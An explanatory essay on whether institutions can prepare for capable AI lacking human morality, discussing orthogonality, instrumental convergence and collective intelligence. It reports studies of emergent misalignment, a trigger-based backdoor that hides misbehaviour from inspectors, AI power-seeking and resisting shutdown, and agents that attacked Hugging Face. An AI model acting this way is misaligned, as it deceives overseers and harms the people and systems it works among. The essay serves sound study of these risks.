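# Can human institutions be organised in advance to handle AI that lacks human morality?

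## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think people should organise through treaties, agencies, company rules and other means before very capable machines exist. They worry that such machines may be much better than people at getting things done and may have no dependable regard for what people think is right. Whether organising early could work depends partly on what such a machine would be, which is a question for philosophy, and partly on how groups of people behave when they are competing and unsure of the facts.

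The philosopher Huw Price (2016), then academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, made the case briefly in *We need the best of human intelligence*. He argued that human-level intelligence already exists in brains, which have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. A machine has neither limit, so it might become far more intelligent than any person. AI also makes money, which pays for more research. Price concluded that people will share the planet with a great deal of non-biological intelligence, that they have "an obvious common interest in getting it right", and that they must "nail it the first time round". He thought no single institution, corporation or nation could manage the task.

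That phrase about the first time can mean two things. Price's stated reason is that humanity will go through this transition only once, unless a calamity ends technological civilisation and survivors have to start again. It does not follow that every mistake is final. Countries also industrialise only once, and many made dreadful mistakes that they later corrected. The stronger reading, that one bad failure would leave nobody able to correct anything, needs a separate argument about how powerful the machines would be and how fast things would go wrong. Organising in advance is prudent if people can survive the early failures and learn from them, and indispensable if they can't.

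Price made no claim about the morals of machines. He also took the common interest for granted and did not ask why people who share an interest so often fail to act on it. He pointed to two signs of progress, an open letter with many thousands of signatures and a new partnership among Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

Ten years later, the demand has become more specific. Jerome Glenn (2026), a futurist who chairs a panel on the subject for the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, wants national licensing systems and a UN agency in place before anyone releases artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the internet. By AGI he means a system that can learn, rewrite its own code to become more intelligent, reason abstractly and solve novel problems on its own, about as well as people or better. He considers this urgent because each company competing to build AGI believes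 it is more responsible than its rivals, and so feels a moral duty to get there first. As a result, they all speed up and may cut corners.

Glenn is hopeful because fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led governments to make agreements during the Cold War. This precedent supports him less than he suggests, because those governments negotiated after the world had seen in 1945 what the weapons did, while he is asking for agreement before any comparable demonstration. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he called it "inevitable" that humanity will lose control without regulation, but in the 2026 essay he called it possible. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough for his purpose, since people insure against many things that are only possible.

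### The argument in five premises

Price and Glenn each run several claims together. Pulled apart, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI can be highly capable without human morality guiding what it does.
2. Humans, organised together, have the ability to contain such an AI.
3. They can overcome the conflicts of interest that would otherwise keep them from acting together.
4. They can organise before the danger is plain.
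5. The institutions they build would work when the test came.

Premise 1 is about the problem, which is AI that lacks human morality. An AI lacks human morality, in this sense, if its choices do not reliably follow the moral concerns most humans share, even when it can describe them perfectly well. The other four premises are about the hoped-for solution.

A critic can reject any of these premises. Someone who thinks that great intelligence brings moral understanding will reject premise 1 and see much less to prepare for. Someone who thinks that a sufficiently clever machine would get round any human arrangement will reject premise 2. Arms races and overfishing are reasons to doubt premise 3. Premise 4 is open to doubt because safety rules often come only after an accident, and premise 5 because emergency plans sometimes go unused in an emergency.

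The doubts about each premise also compound. Suppose premise 1 is true, and someone gives each of the other four an 80 per cent chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. These figures are invented, and the premises are surely not independent, because governments that can settle their conflicts will also find it easier to start early. Still, a person can consistently think each premise likely and doubt that all of them hold. Whether humanity should try to prepare is a separate question from whether it can succeed, and a four-in-ten chance of averting a catastrophe could justify a great deal of work.

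### Institutions, alignment, superintelligence and frontier developers

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and powers through which people act together. In a town's fire brigade, for example, new members replace those who retire, somebody is always on duty, and the officer in charge can order people out of a burning building. Treaties, government agencies and companies' written safety policies are institutions too, though some have much weaker powers than a fire brigade. Institutions matter here because humanity can't act as a single person would. Even if we face this future together, as Price writes, particular people still need the job of noticing trouble and the authority to act on it.

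Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. If parents tell a child to tidy her room and she pushes everything under the bed, the room may pass inspection, but she hasn't done what they meant. An AI that does the equivalent is misaligned. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes something close to this in GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in November 2026. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression of a new product, not a measurement, but it shows how far alignment can lag behind ability in a system that people use every day.

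Alignment and morality are different. An AI that helps a swindler as he wishes is well aligned with its user, while a misaligned AI may only waste its user's time. So a company could make its AI do exactly what customers want and still have built one that lacks human morality.

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. A phone's chess program can beat any grandmaster, but it doesn't qualify because it can only play chess. A single adviser who knew more law than your lawyer and more medicine than your doctor, and who negotiated better than either, would come closer. Noam Brown of OpenAI, whom Zvi quotes, claims that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Even if he is right, that falls well short of the definition, which requires superiority in almost every field.

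Glenn's article for the Club of Rome adds to the definition of superintelligence that it sets its own goals and acts independently of human control. This settles by definition what premise 2 leaves open. The article compares today's narrow AI to a young child, AGI to a teenager over whom parents have some control, and superintelligence to an adult over whom they have none. The comparison explains why Glenn wants people to act during the transition. It also assumes that people can bring up an AI roughly as they bring up a child, which anyone who accepts premise 1 has reason to doubt.

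A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are frontier developers. A bank with a chatbot on its website usually is not, because it rents the underlying model from another firm. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three developers, and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, between 9 and 18 November. An agreement should be easier to negotiate among so few companies. But companies that respond to each other's products within days are under strong pressure not to delay a release while their competitors go ahead.

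### How capable AI systems are now

Acting in advance is urgent because AI systems are improving quickly at work that includes building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The evaluation nonprofit METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, with human researchers still in control of the process.

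Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI measured its own agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. Both points are reasonable, so an institution that had to rely on published evidence would face a trade-off between checking the findings and not helping competitors speed up.

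There is also a good case that the headline numbers overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looked at real work inside the companies and estimated how long a task can be for the AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time. He found about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the AI's favour. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because a system can finish nearly half of the tasks that take a person a few hours and still be dependable only on those that take a quarter of an hour.

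The models also have weak judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful; the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The title of METR's own report on that work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". None of this amounts to superintelligence, but OpenAI's success rate on the shorter of its two groups of tasks doubled in seven months, and governments rarely negotiate a treaty that quickly.

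### Three things "handle" can mean

People who talk about handling dangerous AI may mean not building it, containing it, or limiting the harm once something has gone wrong. Similarly, a family worried about small children and water can decide against a swimming pool, fence the pool, or learn resuscitation. The five premises look quite different depending on which kind of handling is meant.

One way to handle an AI is to prevent people from building it. Institutions then have to restrain companies and governments rather than outwit a machine. Premise 2 is easiest to meet in this case, but premise 3 is hardest, because everyone who stands to gain from building the AI must hold back and trust the others to do the same. Even a much milder request has caused disagreement. The Indian Express reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September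 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed.

It can also mean constraining an AI that people have built, by limiting who may use it, what it can reach and how long it runs unsupervised. Glenn's licences are mostly constraints of this kind. A small working example is the way Anthropic supplies Claude Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic provides it to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some business customers through a security product. This arrangement guards against bad users. An AI lacking human morality would also call for limits on the system itself, and those limits would have to hold even though the system might find gaps in them. Premise 2 is hardest to defend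 in this case.

Or it can mean noticing a failure after it happens, stopping it and repairing the damage. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that its researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent from January to September, and that the growth picked up significantly after its response to that incident. Response depends less on premise 4, because the failure makes the danger plain, though someone must already know whom to call and have the authority to shut a system down. It depends heavily on premise 5. It also works only if people survive the first failure and can still act, so anyone who takes Price's "first time round" in the strong sense cannot rely on it and has to put the effort into prevention and constraint.

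## What it means for an AI to lack human morality

Premise 1 is that an AI can be highly capable without human morality guiding its actions. Philosophers argued about this long before today's models existed, mostly using imaginary machines, and researchers can now run experiments on real ones. Three different kinds of AI would count as lacking human morality, and an institution would have to handle each differently.

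### Unmoved, foreign or unreliable

A swindler usually knows that it's wrong to rob pensioners, so a course in ethics wouldn't stop him. An AI could likewise understand human morality without caring about it. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a superintelligent program whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. The program correctly works out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. Its likely reaction is "Yes, but so what", because it cares only about Go.

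Such an AI would pass an ethics exam, so the exam would be useless for identifying it. The sensible response is to keep the AI out of any job in which people would have to rely on its good faith, just as a medical board strikes off a dishonest doctor however much medicine he knows. Institutions therefore have to judge the AI by how it behaves, including when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

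Another AI might want something that no person wants. Bostrom (2012), a philosopher, gives two examples in *The Superintelligent Will*: an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that calculates the decimals of pi for ever. Such an AI need not wish anyone harm, and people might even do business with it. Häggström tells a story about an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and is captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger AI offers it a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds if it refuses. The paperclip maker calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

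These two AIs reach a deal although they share no values, but the one making the offer is stronger and can read the other's code to check what it wants. People bargaining with a superintelligence would probably have neither advantage. Bostrom also warns that an AI with a non-human goal, such as calculating decimals of pi, might cooperate with people only while this served its goal, and destroy them as soon as it expected that doing so would let it calculate more decimals. An institution could therefore bargain with such an AI only if it also contained the AI within limits that would hold after the AI stopped benefiting from the bargain.

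An AI that lacks human morality may still behave well nearly all the time and go wrong only when its circumstances change. Similarly, an honest bookkeeper may start to falsify the accounts when her firm is about to collapse, which colleagues who knew her in the good years would never have predicted. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes some simple agents that went wrong in a comparable way. Researchers trained one to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. Where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as it could where there were many, and went on to strip the forest where there were fewer.

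These agents had no morals, but an AI could learn honesty in the same patchy way, so that it was honest only in the kinds of situation its trainers had thought of. In that case, a single test before release would miss the problem. An institution would have to monitor the AI for as long as people used it, in the conditions in which they used it, and would need the authority to withdraw it.

All of these AIs could behave perfectly in a test. Thorstad, who thinks that fears of AI catastrophe lack a good argument, accepts that a system bent on disempowering humanity "would hardly serve its goals by telling us of its plans". So an institution that has seen only good behaviour can't conclude that monitoring will be enough, because the AI may be one it ought to exclude.

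### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The word "orthogonal" comes from geometry, where two axes of a graph stand at right angles and a point can be high on one and anywhere at all on the other. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end.
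2. This skill can serve any end.
3. Having more of the skill doesn't force an agent to want anything in particular.
4. So an agent can be extremely intelligent and want almost anything.

Step 1 is a decision about how to use the word "intelligence". A machine that plans brilliantly could be dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent, though people who think real intelligence includes wisdom will dislike this usage. Step 2 is easy to accept, because the same map-reading skill can get an ambulance to the hospital or a getaway car out of town.

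Philosophers disagree mainly about step 3. David Hume thought that a belief can't move anyone to act unless there is also a desire. You may believe that a charity would save a child's life with your money, and still keep the money. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every truth about morality without changing how it acts. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate people on their own, an AI might have desires strong enough to override them. It might be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Or engineers might build a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponded to our beliefs and desires.

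Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be superb at planning. Similarly, an AI might lack whatever faculty a fully reasonable being needs to grasp morality, yet be no less able to achieve its goals.

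The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. A very stupid system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, which may still be very unlikely. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of arguing that a hostile AI could exist and then treating it as probable. The complaint is fair. Premise 1 only needs the possibility, but nobody should spend billions guarding against something merely because it's possible. Bostrom did offer a reason in 2012 for thinking it likely, which was that a simple goal like counting the sand on Boracay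 would be easier to build into a machine than human values. But companies now train their models on an enormous amount of human writing, from which the models learn far more about kindness than about the sand on Boracay.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute goes further and calls much of the theory of existential risk (the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its future) technologically deterministic. Its objection is that some theorists think they can predict human extinction from the nature of the machine, without knowing anything about the world people release it into. Anyone who hopes institutions can help has to accept this criticism to some extent, since institutions are part of that world.

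### Instrumental convergence

If an AI could want almost anything, it might seem that nobody could predict what it would do. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom lists five that would suit nearly any final goal:

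- staying in existence, since an agent that no longer exists can't work towards its goal
- keeping its present goal, since an agent that comes to want something else will stop working on this one
- becoming more intelligent
- getting better technology
- acquiring resources

An AI with a modest goal may still keep using resources without limit. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and no other action would serve its goal better, it will go on checking for ever.

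Thorstad thinks this reasoning moves too quickly from the claim that power would help many agents achieve their goals, to the claim that many agents will seek power, to the claim that they will seek so much of it that humanity will permanently lose control if they succeed. The last claim is much stronger than the first. Money would be useful to Thorstad, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

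His example is good, but it works because he has a conscience. An unmoved AI would ignore his reasons for leaving the bank alone, and an AI with foreign ends might never consider them. So his objection is more persuasive for an AI that has picked up a good deal of human morality than for these two kinds, which would be the most dangerous.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents will seek power. The best-known proof is by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power an agent has in a situation *s*, roughly, as how well it could expect to do from there on:

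Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V*(*s*) is the greatest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. They subtract R(*s*) because power is about the future. E is the average over the different rewards the agent might care about. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. They show that, for most ways of assigning rewards, a situation with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer.

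A toy version shows why this matters for switching an AI off. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can pick one of two other outcomes. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down has the highest value in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on.

Thorstad answers by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If there are ten of these and two outcomes in the room, a harmless state ranks highest in five-sixths of the possible orderings. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep. A clever agent would surely notice that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, but once we allow for that, we can no longer predict much about what it will do from the number of states. He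 also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a reshuffled version of them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. He considers a perfectly rational agent whose preferences are picked at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful whatever one wants. But people can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Whether a ship or a library would make you more powerful, for example, depends on what you want to do. Tarsney finds that the claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or near-absolute power, presumably because that would help with nearly any goal.

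Institutions may never find out what an AI ultimately wants, but they can try to ensure that it can never gain anything close to absolute power.

### Would a more intelligent AI become more moral?

Many people feel that a mind far better than ours would see that cruelty is wrong and act accordingly. They usually cite Immanuel Kant, who thought that greater rationality brings both a better understanding of morality and a stronger motive to follow it. A recent version of the idea, in *Against Coercion* (2026), is that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will end up agreeing about them. Such an AI would follow the true morality whether or not its designers wanted it to, so companies and governments would have to accept that it might rightly refuse their orders.

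Häggström sets out three conditions that would have to hold for intelligence alone to make an AI moral: there must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and discovering it must compel the agent to obey it. Philosophers dispute all three. The last could fail even if the first two hold, just as anyone with the right instruments can find out the height of a mountain, which is an objective fact, without being compelled to climb it.

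An AI might also have a reason to keep its goal after thinking about it. Suppose the paperclip maker wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce, so it would nearly always choose to keep making paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't move beyond this narrow view. Häggström replied that, if it did, making paperclips had never really been its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have such a fixed final goal, which is part of what he was trying to defend.

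An AI that found the true morality and obeyed it might still harm us. Anyone who hopes that AI will discover morality is therefore also assuming that acting on it would be good for humans. In a later book, Bostrom considers what would happen if the true morality required producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence would then have a strong moral reason to turn all available matter into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so it would take us apart.

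*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection, based on biology. It argues that Bostrom is wrong to separate intelligence from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reasonable point about animals, and it counts against the idea that a highly intelligent mind could be given any goal. But a mind can have values without having moral ones, as a cat does when it hunts mice with no concern for their welfare.

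The goals that intelligent minds end up with may be limited in range without all being the same. Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that an AI revising its goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable sets. Its designers would then need to find out which sets are good for people, and start the AI with goals close enough to one of those that it settles there.

### Two notions of intelligence

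Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They deny that these claims together imply a danger to humanity. In their view, "intelligence" has a different meaning in each claim, so the two cannot be combined into one argument.

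They say we lose control to a machine with general intelligence like ours but greater. General intelligence lets people step back from what they are doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a goal that somebody else has set. A chess program has this ability, but it will never act outside the game to threaten anyone.

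Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI assume it could think, "I can win if I pay the human a bribe", and then decide to rob a bank for the money. Yet apparently it could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program clever enough to look beyond the board for ways to win would not also consider whether winning was worth it.

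Häggström answers that the program can consider the thought that some things matter more than Go, and reject it, since intelligence is partly a matter of rejecting false ideas. If "matters" can only mean "matters to me", then for this program it is false that anything matters more than Go. He adds that he can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he sees no second kind of intelligence.

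Häggström has the stronger logical argument, provided that the AI has one fixed goal. Müller and Cannon rightly observe that people revise their goals, which Häggström attributes to people being confused about what they want and therefore easy to influence. But a model that has learned from human writing may well be confused in the same way. It would then be open to persuasion, as we are, and people could persuade it to adopt bad goals as easily as good ones.

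The dispute matters less for building institutions than one might expect. Müller and Cannon end by warning that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly, which is enough for premise 1. They reject the further claim that such an AI would be a superintelligence beyond all control.

### What models learn from human text

AI companies' models have learned from billions of sentences in which people praise, blame and apologise. Thorstad tested one of them with a famous example of an AI that obeys too literally. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he described as far from the best, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no, on the grounds that its aim would be to save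 lives and end suffering. Thorstad thinks that the old stories about AIs causing disaster by obeying too literally depend on machines that understand far less than today's models do.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar impression from a test built on science fiction, a genre full of very capable machines without common sense or empathy. It concludes that the results appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis, because general intelligence seems to come with common sense. But the thesis is only that intelligence and bad goals can go together, so examples of intelligent AI without bad goals don't refute it. The results do suggest that a paperclip maker is less likely.

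These results are less encouraging about the unmoved AI, which would also answer such questions well. A model that gives the right reasons for sparing humanity has shown that it knows them, but not that they govern what it does or would continue to if something changed. Some experiments on GPT-4o itself bear directly on this.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a finished model extra training, known as fine-tuning, to write code with security holes without telling the user. According to a Japanese press release from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. Unexpectedly, it also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. When the researchers asked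 for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity. To other questions it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. In a further test, reported in their earlier paper *Emergent Misalignment*, they changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, so insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause it. It seems to have mattered whether the examples showed someone deceiving a user or helping a student.

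In the other test, they trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The model then showed misaligned behaviour only when the trigger was present. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could have questioned the model at length and found nothing wrong. This is a laboratory example of the unreliable AI. It shows how an institution could monitor a model conscientiously and still miss the problem.

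Other researchers have found the same effect in another model, Llama-3.3-70B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, was not high before the fine-tuning and fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

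The researchers then tried to repair the model by steering it, which means adjusting its internal activity as it runs, in a direction they had taken from the undamaged version. Two forms of steering raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above its original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2 and 20.8 per cent.

The researchers deliberately gave the models bad training, and their experiments don't show that a model would go wrong like this without it. Most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the unrelated questions were not misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but that some questions bring it out much more than others. They could also partly predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after the narrow training by looking at its internal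 activity beforehand. If that holds up, inspectors might learn where to look before anything goes wrong. Betley and colleagues say that many aspects of the effect remain unresolved.

Models absorb human norms from human text. GPT-4o, for example, could tell Thorstad why it was wrong to give everyone cancer. But these norms seem to sit alongside much else that people have written, and a small change can bring out something much worse. Some training on bad code was enough to make the same model recommend human slavery. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had presumably been trained on plenty of text about why breaking into other people's computers is wrong. This evidence makes the paperclip maker look less likely than it did in 2012, and the unreliable AI more likely.

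### Whose morality?

The term "human morality" may sound naive, because humans don't agree about morality. They disagree about abortion, euthanasia, eating animals and when to go to war, and philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist. An AI that shocked people in one country might only have adopted the customs of another.

Müller and Cannon argue that if nobody can say one goal is better than another, someone who warns of a danger to humanity can only mean that it's a danger according to his own ethics, and can't discuss it with people who feel differently. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, yet he argues about ethics almost every day. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the usual theories of moral truth but is as certain as anyone that you mustn't stomp on babies, so people can agree on a moral verdict without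 agreeing on what makes it correct.

For premise 1, they have to agree on very little. It is enough if most people share three concerns:

- nobody should kill or seriously injure people merely because they are in the way
- nobody should deceive people about things on which their lives depend
- nobody should take from people the ability to object, and to put right what has gone wrong

Someone who lives by the Ten Commandments and someone who adds up pleasure and pain will disagree about many things, but both will condemn a machine that kills everyone to improve its record at Go. An AI that takes a side on euthanasia doesn't lack human morality in the sense that matters here, since many decent people are on each side. The third concern is especially useful because people who can still object can go on disagreeing about everything else.

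A few theories reject even this minimum, but each has only a handful of adherents, and premise 1 refers to the concerns that most humans share. Someone who believed that pleasure is the only thing of value, for example, might have to welcome a machine that replaced us all with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom imagines humanity facing such a choice and suggests devoting almost all of the accessible universe to pleasure while keeping the Milky Way for ourselves, which would leave room for both views.

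Exceptions are a more serious problem. Nearly everyone thinks that killing is wrong, yet nearly every government keeps an army. One government may lock up a man as a dangerous agitator while another considers him a brave dissident, and an AI that helped to lock him up would look obedient to the first and monstrous to the second. This disagreement doesn't refute premise 1, because an AI that ignored the shared minimum altogether would frighten both governments. But it does mean that engineers can't simply give an AI "human values", because somebody also has to decide which exceptions the AI may recognise. Governments that agree it must never kill people for convenience may still want very different things from it in a war.

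## Whether humanity as a group can outthink a machine

Premise 2 is that humans, organised together, can contain a highly capable AI that lacks human morality. One person would have little chance against a superintelligence, but a well-organised humanity might keep up with it. People usually tackle their hardest problems together. No single person knows enough to build an airliner, for example, yet companies build hundreds every year.

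### Collective intelligence, crowds and numbers

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, which can be greater or less than that of its members. A surgical team performs operations that no member could perform alone, while a committee of sensible people may adopt a plan that each of them privately thinks is bad. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) uses a narrower, measurable definition, "the general ability of the group to perform a wide variety of tasks". A football team that wins every match but does badly at most other kinds of task may have little of this general ability.

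A larger group isn't always more intelligent. AI Impacts' survey *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. They don't necessarily understand any patient better. Communication also gets harder as a group grows, because five people form ten pairs who may need to talk to each other, while fifty form 1,225. In a 1952 experiment that the survey describes, groups of four did no better than pairs at puzzles similar to Twenty Questions.

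The wisdom of crowds comes from averaging judgements that people make independently, so that their errors cancel out. If *n* people make independent errors of typical size *s*, each as likely to be too high as too low, their average will typically be wrong by *s*/√*n*. For example, if 100 people guess the weight of a cow and each is typically wrong by 50 kilograms, their average will typically be wrong by only 5 kilograms. But if the cow has a thick coat that makes everyone guess 20 kilograms too high, the average will also be about 20 kilograms too high. People's guesses about superintelligence probably contain many shared errors of this kind, because nobody has encountered a superintelligence and many people have seen the same films about AI.

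*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* distinguishes collective intelligence, which depends on people responding to one another, from the wisdom of crowds. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which groups of four solved logical and spatial problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody could solve, most of the suggestions the groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a wrong suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Averaging people's answers can't reject wrong suggestions in this way, because the average includes them along with the good ones.

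### Measuring the intelligence of a group

Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups are generally cleverer than others, as some people seem to be. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five. In their first experiment, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. The groups then played checkers against a computer.

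Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many scores. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18 per cent. In the second experiment, with 152 groups, the figures were 44 and 20 per cent.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound. If *k* tasks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first factor accounts for this share of the variance:

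(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

The five tasks in the first experiment had an average correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The formula gives about 42 per cent for that correlation, close to what the researchers found. But five unrelated tasks would still give 20 per cent. The researchers' own figures fall to 31 per cent in the first experiment and 35 per cent in the second under a stricter method that leaves out variance specific to a single task.

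The collective intelligence factor predicted how well groups played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. Neither the average intelligence of the members nor that of the most intelligent member predicted it significantly. Groups had more collective intelligence when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and took roughly equal turns to speak. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction were poor predictors. If these results are right, whoever sets up an emergency committee on AI should worry less about recruiting exceptionally intelligent members and more about preventing one person from dominating the discussion.

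Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and found too little support for a general factor, which explained little of the variance on many tasks. In Woolley and colleagues' own table, the factor correlated 0.80 with typing but only 0.38 with brainstorming and 0.42 with moral reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that it explained 64 per cent of the variance in typing, 14 per cent in brainstorming and 18 per cent in moral reasoning. Dealing with a dangerous AI would depend much more on thinking of possibilities and making moral decisions than on typing. Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups had hardly tried, and a bored group does badly on every task, which can look like low intelligence.

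Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the critics had misread the correlations and that the data did not support their effort-based explanation. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

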